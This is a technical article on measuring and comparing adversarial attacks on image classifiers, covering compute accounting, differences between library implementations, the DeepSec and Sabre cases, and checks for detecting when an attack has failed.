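Attacks with the same limit can use different numbers of passes. Under ℓ∞ on a network with a certified defence, the original version of APGD averaged 792 passes per image and FMN averaged 1,968. A paper should therefore report the average number of passes as well as the limit.

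A pass count also doesn't include any work the attack does outside the model. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, one library's ℓ∞ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack took 2,270 seconds for 1,997 passes per image, more than eight times as long as FMN, which took 264 seconds for 2,000.

How much this extra work matters depends on the model. One ℓ2 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack made about 2,000 passes, as did DDN, but took about 20 seconds longer on both the undefended network and the certified one. DDN needed 262 seconds on the undefended network, so the Carlini–Wagner attack was only 8% slower there. The certified network was much faster to run, and DDN needed only 3.7 seconds on it, so the Carlini–Wagner attack took more than six times as long. A ratio of running times measured on one model may therefore be far off on another.

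### How batch size changes running times

An attack's running time depends on how well its code uses a graphics card's ability to process many images at once. For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, AttackBench's main results list 711.5 seconds for APGD and 284.6 seconds for Matyasko and Chau's PDPGD, with 128 images per batch on an Nvidia V100 card. With one image per batch, the times are 10.0 and 12.4 seconds, so APGD is the faster attack.

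The main results give each attack's time on its slowest model, as a comparison with the results for individual models shows. That model was the undefended network for APGD and an adversarially trained one for PDPGD, which makes the gap look larger than it is. The following table compares the attacks on the same models and includes a second version of APGD, from the library AdvLib.

| Attack and code | Undefended network: passes | Seconds | Adversarially trained network: passes | Seconds |
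|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, original code | 1,896 | 711.5 | 1,850 | 446.6 |
| APGD, AdvLib | 1,990 | 263.7 | 1,990 | 278.2 |
| PDPGD, AdvLib | 1,940 | 269.7 | 1,798 | 284.6 |

On the undefended network, APGD's original code was 2.6 times slower than PDPGD, but AdvLib's version of APGD was slightly faster than PDPGD. The slowness came from the original code rather than the APGD method.

The likely cause is the search for the smallest budget that works, because each image in a batch may need a different budget. Of the libraries in AttackBench, only AdvLib lets a fixed-budget attack use a separate budget for each image. With the other libraries, the evaluator presumably has to split the batch into smaller groups, which uses the GPU less efficiently. A batch of one image doesn't need splitting, which would explain why APGD's disadvantage disappears at that batch size.

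In the single-image test, APGD made 1,584 passes and PDPGD made 2,000. Both took about 6 milliseconds per pass, so APGD finished sooner only because it made fewer passes. In this case the pass count gives a good idea of the relative compute the two methods need, while the time for a batch of 128 mostly reflects how the code handles batches.

Large batches still take much less time per image. The recorded times must be for one batch, because a single card could not have run 2,000 passes on each of 10,000 images in a few minutes. PDPGD therefore took about 2 seconds per image in batches of 128, compared with 12.4 seconds for an image run alone. Someone who has to test thousands of images should measure time at the batch size they will use.

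### Stopping early

Many attacks stop processing an image before they reach their limit. A fixed-budget attack can stop at the first success, since a second success within the same budget would not change the result. The average computation it uses per image then depends on how robust the model is. If an attack breaks 60% of images after 20 iterations each and runs for 100 iterations on the rest without success, it averages 52 iterations per image. On a weaker model where it breaks every image after 20 iterations, it averages 20.

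The average should include failures. In this example, the average over successes is 20 iterations for both models, which leaves out most of the iterations spent on the more robust one. If an attack fails on all the difficult images, its average over successes can be very low.

A minimum-norm attack usually keeps looking for a smaller perturbation after its first success, but DeepFool and VFGA stop early. VFGA was the fastest of the leading ℓ0 attacks in AttackBench, but on ImageNet it found a successful perturbation of any size for only 63.6% of images, while σ-zero succeeded on all of them.

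Early stopping reduces the number of passes more reliably than it reduces running time. Suppose 127 images in a batch of 128 need 20 iterations and the last needs 1,000. The average is about 28 iterations per image, but the batch still takes 1,000 iterations. The later iterations are faster only if the code removes finished images from the batch, and even then a single image uses the GPU inefficiently. The running time may therefore depend largely on a few difficult images.

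Transfer attacks need a different stopping rule because success on the attacker's local models doesn't guarantee success on the target. In Suya and colleagues' experiments, the attacks fooled the local models almost immediately, while success on the target was still low and rising. The local loss was also unreliable for deciding when to stop, since SMIMI-FGSM's success rate against an adversarially trained target peaked after about ten iterations, while the local loss kept improving until the end of the run.

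An attacker who can't query the target can't tell at which iteration the success rate peaks, so reporting the best iteration on the test images would overstate what such an attacker could achieve. A fairer method is to choose the number of iterations using other images, preferably with other target models, and then keep it fixed.

### Plotting the result against cost

A result from one amount of computation doesn't show whether the attack would improve with more. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report the median ℓ2 perturbation size and average number of gradient computations for each attack. The table gives some of their results for an MNIST network trained to be verifiably robust and an adversarially trained ImageNet network. SuperDeepFool is their own attack, and ALMA is a minimum-norm attack that adjusts its penalty as it runs.

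| Attack | MNIST: median | Gradients | ImageNet: median | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 5.31 | 43 | 1.36 | 34 |
| SuperDeepFool | 1.37 | 52 | 0.80 | 49 |
| ALMA | 1.26 | 1,000 | 0.85 | 100 |
| FMN | 1.34 | 1,000 | 0.82 | 1,000 |
| DDN | 1.46 | 1,000 | 1.10 | 1,000 |
| FAB | 3.34 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 900 |

SuperDeepFool best combines small perturbations with few gradient computations here. On ImageNet, it found the smallest perturbations and used far fewer gradients than any other attack except DeepFool. On MNIST, ALMA's median perturbation was 8% smaller than SuperDeepFool's, but ALMA used about 19 times as many gradients.

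These figures don't show how quickly the other attacks reached their final medians, because ALMA, FMN, DDN and FAB ran for a number of iterations chosen in advance. If FMN had nearly reached its ImageNet median after 100 steps, most of the 1,000 gradients in the table would have been unnecessary. Longer runs did help on the MNIST network, where cutting ALMA from 1,000 iterations to 100 made its median four times as large, and the same cut to FMN reduced the share of images it fooled from 89% to 68%.

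Plotting the median perturbation size or success rate against model passes would show this for every run length, including where one attack overtakes another. If an attack's step size is constant, the evaluator can produce the curve from one long run by recording the best result after each iteration. FMN reduces its step size according to the planned length of the run, so its first 100 iterations in a 1,000-iteration run differ from a complete 100-iteration run. Each point on its curve needs a separate run, or the curve will make FMN look worse at short run lengths than it is.

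Older experiments show how much computation an evaluator can use for little benefit. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) timed four attacks on 500 CIFAR-10 images with one graphics card. Their own attack divides the input space into regions where a ReLU network is linear and looks for the smallest perturbation in one region at a time. The last column gives the accuracy of an undefended network at an ℓ2 budget of 0.3.

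| Attack | Length of run | Time | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | until the first error | under 1 minute | 33.8% |
| PGD | 10,000 restarts of 40 steps | about 18 hours per budget | 23.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 40 search rounds of up to 100,000 steps | 55 hours | 21.6% |
| Linear regions | 3 starting points, 400 regions each | 150 hours | 22.0% |

PGD's 18 hours cover only one budget, so they can't be compared directly with Carlini–Wagner's 55 hours. At that rate, PGD would take 90 hours for the five budgets in the experiment.

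The Carlini–Wagner run was also much longer than necessary. Cutting it from 100,000 steps per round to 10,000 changed robust accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points (one image out of 500) at any of the five budgets. The linear-region attack levelled off early in some tests. On a network for recognising traffic signs, its results after about 15 regions were almost the same as after 500.

A flat curve shows that continuing the same search is unlikely to help, but a different attack may still do much better. On Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, the Carlini–Wagner attack left 77.4% accuracy with the shorter rounds and 77.6% with the longer ones, while the linear-region attack reduced accuracy to 25.8%.

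### What to report

The most useful measure of a white-box attack's computation is the number of passes per input, with forward and backward passes listed separately. The count should include restarts, searches over budgets or constants, and failed runs. Both the average and the maximum are useful, because early stopping can make them very different. For a black-box attack, the paper should give the number of queries and the local running time.

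Researchers who report a running time should also give the graphics card model, batch size and software version, and say whether the time covers one batch or the whole test set. They should also say whether other jobs were running. Suya and colleagues ran one job at a time, while Cinà and colleagues used a shared computing cluster, where other users' jobs may affect the timings.

Many graphics cards run faster with 16-bit numbers than with the usual 32-bit ones, but 16-bit numbers can be too coarse for small perturbations. In the bfloat16 format, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256 apart, which is almost exactly one brightness step. If the image is stored in this format, a change of 0.0006, the ℓ∞ threshold that Brendel and colleagues used for an undefended ImageNet network, would disappear from every pixel in that range. In the float16 format the gap is about 0.0005, so the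 same change would be rounded to one such gap.

Finally, the paper should describe the stopping rule and how the evaluator chose the run length. For an invented PGD evaluation, all this could fit in two sentences: "We ran PGD for at most 500 steps per image and stopped at the first success, using on average 210 forward and 209 backward passes, counting images where the attack failed. Each batch of 128 images took 95 seconds in 32-bit precision on one V100 card with no other jobs running."

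## Why the same attack gives different results in different code

Researchers who propose a new attack can run a baseline attack from its inventors' published code, use a version from a software library, or reimplement it from its description. They list the baseline under the same name in every case, but these versions can find very different perturbations on the same model and images.

### How an attack reaches a new paper

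The inventors' code is the best evidence of how they intended the attack to work. But it may support only one machine learning framework or dataset, so many researchers use a library that offers many attacks through one interface. Common choices are Foolbox, CleverHans, ART (Adversarial Robustness Toolbox), Torchattacks, DeepRobust and AdvLib (Adversarial Library). According to *Evaluating the Evaluators*, public libraries often contain rewritten attacks that nobody has validated against the original code.

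A library can also wrap another library's code. SecML-Torch calls AdvLib's PGD through its own interface, so bugs and fixes in AdvLib also affect SecML-Torch users. But the wrapper has its own defaults, including one restart and the cross-entropy loss.

Sometimes a library uses a familiar name for a different attack. According to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* documentation, its version of AutoAttack by default runs PGD, APGD with each of two losses, DeepFool and Square Attack, but not the original's FAB and targeted APGD. Its default budget is 0.3, which is usual for MNIST but almost ten times the usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10. A paper that reports AutoAttack results should specify which implementation it used.

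Many ART attacks also use the model's predictions as the correct labels unless the user supplies the true ones. If the model already misclassifies an image, the attack then tries to change the wrong prediction, possibly to the right one.

Default run lengths can be far shorter than those in published experiments:

| Attack | Library default | A published run, for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| APGD | Torchattacks: 10 steps | 100 steps in the original AutoAttack |
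| DDN | Foolbox: 100 steps | 1,000 steps in AttackBench |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | ART: 10 rounds of 10 steps | 20 rounds of 10,000 steps in the original paper |

(ART's version also searches for a good step length at each step, which the original does not.)

Running an attack for fewer steps can change how it behaves. APGD, for example, checks its progress at intervals that depend on the planned number of steps. In the Torchattacks code, the first check of a 100-step run comes after 22 steps, and later checks are at least six steps apart. In a 10-step run, the first check comes after two steps, and the attack then checks after every step. A single step that fails to increase the loss is then enough to halve the step size. APGD is meant to explore with long steps before refining its result, but in a short run it can start refining almost at once.

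The same code resets the random number generator to a fixed seed at every call. Someone who runs the attack five times to see how much the results vary will get the same starting points each time, unless they change the seed.

### DeepSec, a benchmark with faulty attacks

In 2019, Ling and colleagues presented DeepSec, an early attempt to compare attacks in one framework, in *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*. They wrote their own implementations of 16 attacks and 13 defences. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, Carlini (2019) examined four of the attacks and one of the defences and found at least one significant flaw in each.

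The attacks were much weaker than they should have been. These are the success rates on MNIST, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 for all but JSMA, which changes a limited share of the pixels:

| Attack | DeepSec | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, a single gradient step | 30.4% | 66%, Carlini's version on the same model |
| JSMA | 76% | 95%, CleverHans |
| BIM, repeated gradient steps | 75.6% | 100%, earlier work |
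| PGD | 82.4% | 100%, earlier work |

The FGSM comparison is the most informative because it holds the model fixed. The last two comparisons use different models, which could explain part of those gaps.

The FGSM gap is too large to be due to chance. Carlini ran DeepSec's version 16 times and got a mean success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so 66% is almost five standard deviations above the mean. But the variation was still large enough to make many of DeepSec's other comparisons between attacks unreliable, and the paper gave no error bars.

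DeepSec implemented adversarial training incorrectly. It trained a smaller network than the method calls for, mixed unaltered images into the training data, and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83. It then ranked this defence below a weaker form of adversarial training, contrary to earlier results.

DeepSec's experimental design had flaws that correct attack code would not have fixed. DeepSec created its adversarial examples on undefended models and then tested them on the defended ones, which measures how well the examples transfer. It also kept only the examples that had fooled the undefended model, so the success rates of different attacks were shares of different numbers of images. On one defended network, a single-step attack succeeded on about 52 of 134 images (39%), and its stronger, repeated version succeeded on 163 of 1,000 (16.3%).

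DeepSec's developers replied to the issue Carlini (2019) opened on the project's GitHub page, saying that users could attack most defended models directly by swapping in the defended model's file. That would address the transfer problem for new experiments, but it would not fix the weak attacks or the published results. As of August 2024, the code had last changed on 21 May 2019, the month of the critique, according to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects.

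Carlini objected to DeepSec's developers rewriting attacks without comparing their versions with the correct ones already in CleverHans, but he did not object to rewriting attacks as such. An independent version can expose errors in the original, but only if someone compares the two.

### AttackBench's 102 implementations

AttackBench made that comparison for 20 attacks. Cinà and colleagues took versions from the six libraries named above and, where available, from the inventors' own code. They count each combination of attack, norm and source separately, which gives 102 implementations: 6 for ℓ0, 21 for ℓ1, 42 for ℓ2 and 33 for ℓ∞.

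Cinà and colleagues ran all 102 implementations on five CIFAR-10 models, using the full test set of 10,000 images. One model was undefended, two were adversarially trained, one had a certified defence, and one had a defence that obscures gradients. For ImageNet, they kept 35 implementations, leaving out some that had done badly on CIFAR-10, and tested them on 5,000 images with one undefended and three adversarially trained models.

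The tests used each implementation's default settings, except that run lengths were adjusted to the cap of 2,000 model passes per image. Most versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack needed further changes because their default searches were far too long. The results therefore fairly represent what a user gets without tuning, but a low score may be due to poor default settings rather than the attack itself.

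AttackBench scores each implementation by how close its perturbation sizes come to the best-known distances. A score of 100% means the implementation matched the best-known distance for every image on every model. Rony and Ben Ayed, who co-wrote AttackBench, also wrote AdvLib, which did well overall. But on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, AdvLib's ℓ2 version of PGD scored 29%, while Foolbox's scored 86%.

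### Restarts that use up the cap

ART's version of APGD is the one whose restarts use up AttackBench's passes before it reaches the smaller budgets. It starts from five random points at each budget, and the original starts from one. These are their average scores on the CIFAR-10 models:

| Norm | Original code | ART |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 90.9% | 25.6% |
| ℓ2 | 92.9% | 71.5% |
| ℓ∞ | 97.5% | 77.5% |

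Each run of 100 steps takes about 200 passes, so five failed runs at one budget use about 1,000 passes, and failing at two budgets reaches the cap of 2,000.

Suppose an attack can break an image at any ℓ1 budget of at least 4. AttackBench searches for the smallest such budget, starting at 10. The attack succeeds at 10 and 5, then fails at 2.5 and 3.75. With one run per budget, the search can continue and end at about 4.00, but with five runs per budget it has no passes left after the second failure and returns 5, which is 25% too large.

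This difference comes from how ART's default of five restarts interacts with the benchmark's cap, and the code itself may be correct. An evaluator who uses ART at one fixed budget with no cap would probably benefit from the extra restarts. ART's current documentation still gives five as the default, so anyone who repeats the experiment should set it to one.

The restarts probably don't explain the whole ℓ1 gap, because ART uses five restarts under every norm but loses only about 20 points under ℓ2 and ℓ∞. ART may also be running a different algorithm under ℓ1. AttackBench lists the original ℓ1 version as a separate attack, introduced in a later paper, while ART's documentation cites only the earlier AutoAttack paper.

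ART also computes fewer gradients per forward pass. On the model where its ℓ1 score was lowest, 3%, it made 1,098 forward passes and computed 482 gradients per image. The original made 935 forward passes and computed 915 gradients, and scored 97%.

The later summary in *Evaluating the Evaluators* attributes the 90.9% to AdvLib, but the per-model results in the extended version of Cinà and colleagues' paper show that it belongs to the original code. AdvLib's average works out to about 81%.

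### Different loss functions

On ImageNet, the original APGD code did much worse than AdvLib's version, scoring 36.2% under ℓ2 and 39.1% under ℓ∞, compared with 95.9% and 97%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original uses cross-entropy by default, while AdvLib uses the DLR loss. Neither choice is a coding error, and running the attack longer wouldn't necessarily close the gap, since cross-entropy can leave it without a useful gradient.

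The loss is a plausible cause, but nobody has shown that it explains the whole difference. On the CIFAR-10 models, the two versions had similar ℓ2 averages, 92.9% for the original and about 91% for AdvLib. On the same ImageNet models, the original code scored 98% under ℓ1, which is hard to explain if it used cross-entropy there too. The summary of the best attacks also lists the two versions as performing similarly under ℓ2 on ImageNet, which contradicts the 36.2%.

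Running both the original code and AdvLib with each of the two losses on the same images would show whether the default loss causes the gap. If the gap remains when both use the same loss, something else differs between them.

### More passes for each step

Some versions of FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack run a separate backward pass for each of two class scores, so each step uses more of the cap than necessary.

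The table compares five versions of the ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner attack on two CIFAR-10 networks. The number of passes includes both forward and backward passes. Every version succeeded on at least 99% of the images on both networks.

| Library | Undefended: passes | Score | Adversarially trained: passes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 999 + 999 | 96.0% | 999 + 999 | 81.3% |
| Foolbox | 780 + 780 | 95.8% | 616 + 616 | 77.0% |
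| CleverHans | 1,000 + 1,000 | 95.5% | 1,000 + 1,000 | 95.2% |
| ART | 475 + 1,524 | 84.8% | 478 + 1,521 | 88.6% |
| Torchattacks | 201 + 201 | 65.3% | 230 + 230 | 44.8% |

ART made about three backward passes for every forward pass. This probably worsened its results on the undefended network, but it still beat AdvLib and Foolbox on the adversarially trained one, so computation per step explains only part of the difference. Torchattacks stopped after using about a fifth of its allowed computation, so a larger limit would not have helped.

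The AdvLib, Foolbox and CleverHans libraries give results within half a point of each other on the undefended network but up to 18 points apart on the second network. Researchers who check a library's version of an attack only on one easy model may therefore miss a large difference on a robust one.

### Whether the result must be a real image

Two versions can also differ in what they accept as a finished adversarial example. AdvLib's ordinary version of DDN scored 82.4% on the same adversarially trained network, while a second version, DDN-NQ, scored 98.0% with the same number of passes.

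The label presumably stands for "no quantisation", meaning the attack skips DDN's rounding of pixels to whole brightness steps. Without rounding, the attack can find smaller perturbations, but an ordinary image file may not be able to store them. Both versions are legitimate, but a fair comparison applies the same rule to every attack. If a new attack doesn't round but its DDN baseline does, the baseline is at a disadvantage.

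### Crashes and silent failures

Other differences come from faults, which no number of extra passes would cure. Cinà and colleagues describe three that stop an attack before it finishes:

| Code | What causes the crash |
|---|---|
| Brendel–Bethge, original code | at least one image in the batch still has no misclassified starting point after initialisation |
| DeepFool, Torchattacks | certain class labels lead to an out-of-range index when the attack processes a batch |
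| FMN under ℓ0, Foolbox | an out-of-range index when the attack projects the perturbation |

Users of newer versions can test for the first two crashes with an image that has no valid starting point and a batch that contains every label. A short ℓ0 run on a mixed batch is a reasonable check for the third.

An attack can also fail without crashing, which is harder to notice. Foolbox's version of Brendel–Bethge finished its ℓ2 run on the undefended CIFAR-10 network with a success rate of 5.4%. It averaged 634 forward passes per image and made no backward passes. The attack needs a gradient for every step along the boundary, so it can't have taken a single step on a typical image. It apparently spent its forward passes looking for a starting point.

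In Brendel and colleagues' own ℓ2 comparison, the attack started from dataset images of another class and was best or tied for best on every model. Its place near the bottom of AttackBench's ranking is therefore evidence about the default initialisation much more than about the method.

Torchattacks' version of APGD failed when run with 128 images per batch. It made one forward pass per image and no backward passes, so its only "successes" were images the model had already misclassified. With one image per batch, it worked normally and tied for first place under ℓ∞ with the original code and AdvLib, at 98.5%. The fault could be in the library or in how the benchmark passed batches to it.

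The scores are unreliable for runs like this. On one adversarially trained network, the version that took no steps still has an ℓ∞ score of 61.7%, although an attack that finds no adversarial perturbations should by definition score zero. Comparisons are safer between implementations that succeed on nearly every image.

A success rate near 100% doesn't show that an attack finds small perturbations. Foolbox's ℓ2 version of FMN succeeded on every image for four of the five CIFAR-10 models, but its scores averaged 54%, compared with 89% for the original code. Something in the ℓ2 version evidently made the perturbations larger than necessary, though Cinà and colleagues don't identify the cause. Foolbox and the original code had the same reported scores under ℓ1 and ℓ∞, so a library's version of an attack can be reliable in one norm but not in another.

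FAB's success rate under ℓ1 also differed between implementations. On the undefended network, the original code succeeded on 94% of images and Torchattacks' version on 5%, although both averaged 311 forward and 1,544 backward passes. Torchattacks probably found many of the same perturbations and then discarded them for exceeding a size limit. Its documentation gives FAB a default budget of 8/255, even though FAB is a minimum-norm attack. Under ℓ1, that budget would allow a total change of only 0.03 across all pixels. Torchattacks' version succeeded on every image under ℓ2, so the benchmark must have used a looser limit there, or none.

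On the project's website, Cinà and colleagues warn that such errors may have inflated published results. A faulty baseline makes a new attack look better than it is. AttackBench did not rerun the experiments in those papers, so we don't know how many published rankings would change.

### Sabre, a defence that changed with its code

A defence's code can be as unreliable as an attack's. IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, accepted Sabre, a defence against adversarial examples, for 2024. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) found signs of gradient masking in Sabre's evaluation, where a defence hides useful gradients from the attack without making the model robust. The cause was a bug in the evaluation code, and correcting one line reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%.

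In response, the Sabre team changed the defence and added a component that the paper had not described. Carlini found a second bug in the new version and, by changing one more line, brought robust accuracy below that of the baseline. After Carlini published the critique on 6 May 2024, the team changed the defence again. By 27 May, Carlini had revised the critique and reduced robust accuracy to 0% again, this time by disabling one line during the attack.

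White-box attackers may compute gradients from any modified copy of the model, including one with part of the defence disabled. The result counts as long as the perturbed image fools the complete defence.

The three versions of Sabre that Carlini attacked are different defences. Someone who rebuilt Sabre from the original paper alone would have left out the component that the authors added in the second version.

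This account comes from the defence's critic, but whether or not the criticism is fair, a statement such as "Sabre has a robust accuracy of 0%" is incomplete without the version of the defence's code. A paper should also identify the version of the attack code, by the library's version number or, for code from a repository, the exact revision, and list every setting that differs from the default.

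### Which images were attacked

Two researchers with identical code can get different results if they use different test images. Attacking a whole test set is often too slow, so papers use subsets, and many don't record which images were in them. Two random sets of 1,000 images from CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images have about 100 in common. If an attack's true success rate is 50%, its rates on two independent samples of 1,000 can easily differ by four percentage points.

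To identify the subset of images used, AttackBench records a hash of each input, a short code computed from its contents. Cinà and colleagues use SHA-512, a standard method that produces a 64-byte code. Two different inputs will practically never share a code, and nobody can reconstruct an image from its code. A list of image numbers would work only if everyone had the same copy of the dataset in the same order. Publishing the images would be more reliable but may violate their licence.

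AttackBench stores a hash of each test image with the perturbation sizes, pass counts and running time for that image. Another researcher can find the same images by hashing their own copy of the dataset and looking for matches. They can then compare a new attack with the stored results image by image, even if the new attack processed the images in a different order. Published medians and success rates don't allow these paired comparisons.

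Hashes also reveal differences in how images were prepared. ImageNet photographs come in many sizes, so researchers resize and crop them before attacking. If two programs resize a photograph slightly differently, the hashes won't match, even if the images look the same. A mismatch doesn't show how large the difference is, or whether it comes from a different photograph or a different resizing method, so it helps to publish the image numbers and preparation code along with the hashes, if the licence permits.

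## Checking and tuning a baseline attack before reporting it

A few short runs before the main experiment can reveal many faults in a baseline attack. Carlini and colleagues give a long list of checks but warn against following it blindly, because a useless defence could pass every check and some of the strongest known defences do not pass them all.

### Reproducing a published result

It is best to start by running the attack on a model from the paper that introduced it, using that paper's settings. If the result differs from the published one by more than sampling error, the code, settings, images or distance scale must differ. The evaluator should find out which before running the attack on other models.

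The Brendel–Bethge attack shows how much this can matter. Its inventors tested it on Madry and colleagues' MNIST network, and Pintor, Brendel and colleagues later reran it on the same network to compare it with FMN. Both papers used 1,000 images and kept the best result for each image over several runs. These are the median perturbation sizes:

| Norm | Brendel–Bethge, original paper | Brendel–Bethge, rerun | FMN |
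|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 56 | 8 | 9 |
| ℓ1 | 2.96 | 5.81 | 2.95 |
| ℓ2 | 1.15 | 1.34 | 1.23 |
| ℓ∞ | just under 0.33 | 0.330 | 0.339 |

(The original ℓ0 and ℓ1 figures appear to be divided by the number of pixels, so the table multiplies them by 784. The original ℓ∞ figure follows from an accuracy of 49.1% at a budget of 0.33.)

The original and rerun results agree only under ℓ∞. FMN beats the rerun under ℓ1 and ℓ2, but it ties with the original under ℓ1 and loses to it under ℓ2. Under ℓ0 the rerun did seven times better than the original, so the original run evidently missed much smaller perturbations. The original experiment started from the closest image of another class and repeated each setting five times, while the rerun used three random starting images, but nobody has shown whether this explains the gaps.

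If the original model is unavailable, Carlini and colleagues suggest attacking a defence that others have already broken, or a deliberately weak model.

### Checks that need no published result

With an unlimited budget, an attack should succeed on every image, because it can replace the image with one from another class. If it doesn't, the evaluator is applying it incorrectly. For a minimum-norm attack, the evaluator only needs to count the images for which it returns any adversarial example. To check a fixed-budget attack, the evaluator needs to raise ε and usually the step size too. Fifty PGD steps of 0.003 can move a pixel by at most 0.15, so the attack may fail at ε = 1 only because its steps are too small.

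A median ℓ2 perturbation above 9 on MNIST must be wrong whatever the model, because more than half of the digits have an image with a different label within that distance.

An attack's success rate should never fall as the budget grows, because every perturbation within 4/255 is also within 8/255. Checking this is useful only for fixed-budget attacks, since success rates computed from a minimum-norm attack's distances can't fall as the budget grows. It is best to check image by image, because the total can rise from 400 to 450 successes even if the attack fails at 8/255 on 30 images where it succeeded at 4/255. A likely cause of such failures is a step size that suits one budget but not the other.

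To check that an attack ran long enough, the evaluator should double the number of steps. A clear improvement means that the original run was too short. The longer run cannot do worse if it follows the same path and keeps its best image. If it does worse, the code may be returning its last image, or its step sizes may depend on the planned run length, as FMN's do. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of one brightness level each, but they mention a case that needed a million.

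An iterative attack should also beat a one-step attack, because it can take the same first step and then correct it. If the one-step attack fools the model on more images, the iterative one is probably faulty. Plotting the loss after each step for a single image often helps find the problem. If the loss jumps up and down instead of moving mostly in the intended direction, shorter steps may work better.

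Carlini and colleagues also recommend comparing the attack with random noise, by trying a few hundred thousand random perturbations on each of about a hundred images. If noise finds an adversarial example that the gradient attack missed, the attack needs improvement.

### Six ways an attack can fail

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned checks like these into measurements that software can make automatically. They describe six failures:

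| Failure | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | computing the gradient gives an error or zero | replace the faulty component when computing gradients |
| Noisy gradient | the loss differs widely between almost identical images | average the loss over many random changes to the input |
| Discarded success | the last image is not adversarial, but an earlier one is | return the best image |
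| Unfinished search | the loss is still improving at the end | use more steps or longer ones |
| Ignored defence | the image fools the simplified model the attack used, but not the full one | include the whole defence in the attack |
| Stuck search | the attack fails even with an unlimited budget | change the loss |

The evaluator first checks the gradient on about ten images, because a full run is pointless without a useful gradient. After the full run, the evaluator checks for discarded successes, unfinished searches and ignored defences. If the attack still fails and none of these explains it, the evaluator tries an unlimited budget on a few images.

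To measure noise, the software computes the loss L₀ at the image and the losses L₁ to L₁₀₀ at random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001:

V = average of |L₀ − Lᵢ| / |L₀|, capped at 1

A value of 10% or more triggers the warning. The two defences with noisy gradients averaged 41% and 100%, and every other model was at about 3% or below.

To measure convergence, the software tracks the lowest loss so far and calculates what share of its total fall came in the last ten steps. If that share is above 1%, the search counts as unfinished. For example, if the lowest loss fell by 8 over the run, from 5 to −3, and 0.1 of that came in the last ten steps, the share is 0.1/8, or 1.25%, so the search is unfinished.

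Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues repeated the original evaluations of seven defences on 100 images each, then repaired the attacks. The last two columns give APGD's results without repair.

| Defence | Main problems | Original robust accuracy | After repair | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | no usable gradient | 95% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all | noisy gradient, discarded successes | 67% | 9% | 35% | 28% |
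| Random input transformations | noisy gradient, discarded successes | 32% | 0% | 12% | 12% |
| Ensemble diversity | unfinished search | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector based on local changes | unfinished and stuck searches | 77% | 1% | 3% | 68% |
| JPEG compression | ignored defence | 74% | 1% | 51% | 70% |
| Deep neural rejection | unfinished and stuck searches | 75% | 3% | 2% | 20% |

The drops are far too large to be due to the small number of images. Some of the original mistakes were simple. For example, the ensemble-diversity evaluation used ten PGD steps of 0.003, which can move a pixel by at most 0.030 from its original value, so the attack could not reach the edge of its 0.031 budget.

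Other repairs took more thought. JPEG compression has no useful gradient, so the repaired attack applied the compression normally when computing the prediction but treated it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient. This technique, called BPDA, works when a component changes its input only slightly. Designing a better loss for a stuck search is hard to automate. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-evaluated thirteen defences, describes a similar process of improving the loss, running the attack and using the results to improve the loss again.

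Neither version of APGD worked everywhere, so running a well-known automatic attack does not replace these checks. The repaired attack on k-winners-take-all still triggered two warnings, which suggests that even 9% was too high.

You can't tell from a warning how wrong a result is. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues also ran APGD on six other published defences. Even with an unlimited budget, it failed on at least two of ten images for each defence, and they called these evaluations unreliable. Yet on Carmon and colleagues' model, one of the six, APGD gave robust accuracies of 59% and 55% on 100 images, close to the 59.5% from the best evaluation known at the time. The search can evidently get stuck on some images without making robust accuracy at the usual budget much too high.

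### Returning the last image instead of the best

Suppose PGD crosses the decision boundary at step 20, crosses back at step 40 and stops at step 50. It has found an adversarial example, but code that returns only the final image reports a failure. The extended version of *Indicators of Attack Failure* lists this fault in the PGD code of four popular libraries: CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6.

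The fault matters most when the loss is noisy. On k-winners-take-all, the original attack found a successful adversarial example and then discarded it for 23% of images, so returning the best image found would by itself have reduced robust accuracy from 67% to about 44%. PGD discarded no successes on an undefended network or an adversarially trained one. Old PGD results from these libraries are therefore not all wrong, but those for unusual defences are worth rechecking.

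The evaluator can fix this by wrapping the model or the attack in code that saves the best image found so far, as AttackBench does. For a minimum-norm attack, the best image is the adversarial image with the smallest perturbation. For a fixed-budget attack, any adversarial image within the budget counts. If the defence is randomised, an image may be misclassified once by chance, so the evaluator should test the saved image several times.

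AutoAttack has a related problem in transfer attacks. When it finds no adversarial example for the model it is attacking, it returns the original image and discards the perturbed one, which might still have fooled the target model. This makes no difference if the attacked model is also the target.

### Planting an adversarial example

When an attack fails, the evaluator usually can't tell whether there was anything to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, solve this by changing the model so that an adversarial example certainly exists. For each test image x and budget ε, the test works as follows:

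1. Draw random points well inside the budget, and others at a distance of exactly ε from x.
2. Run all of them through the network up to its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer that puts x and the inner points in one class and the outer points in the other. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on this two-class model, starting from x.

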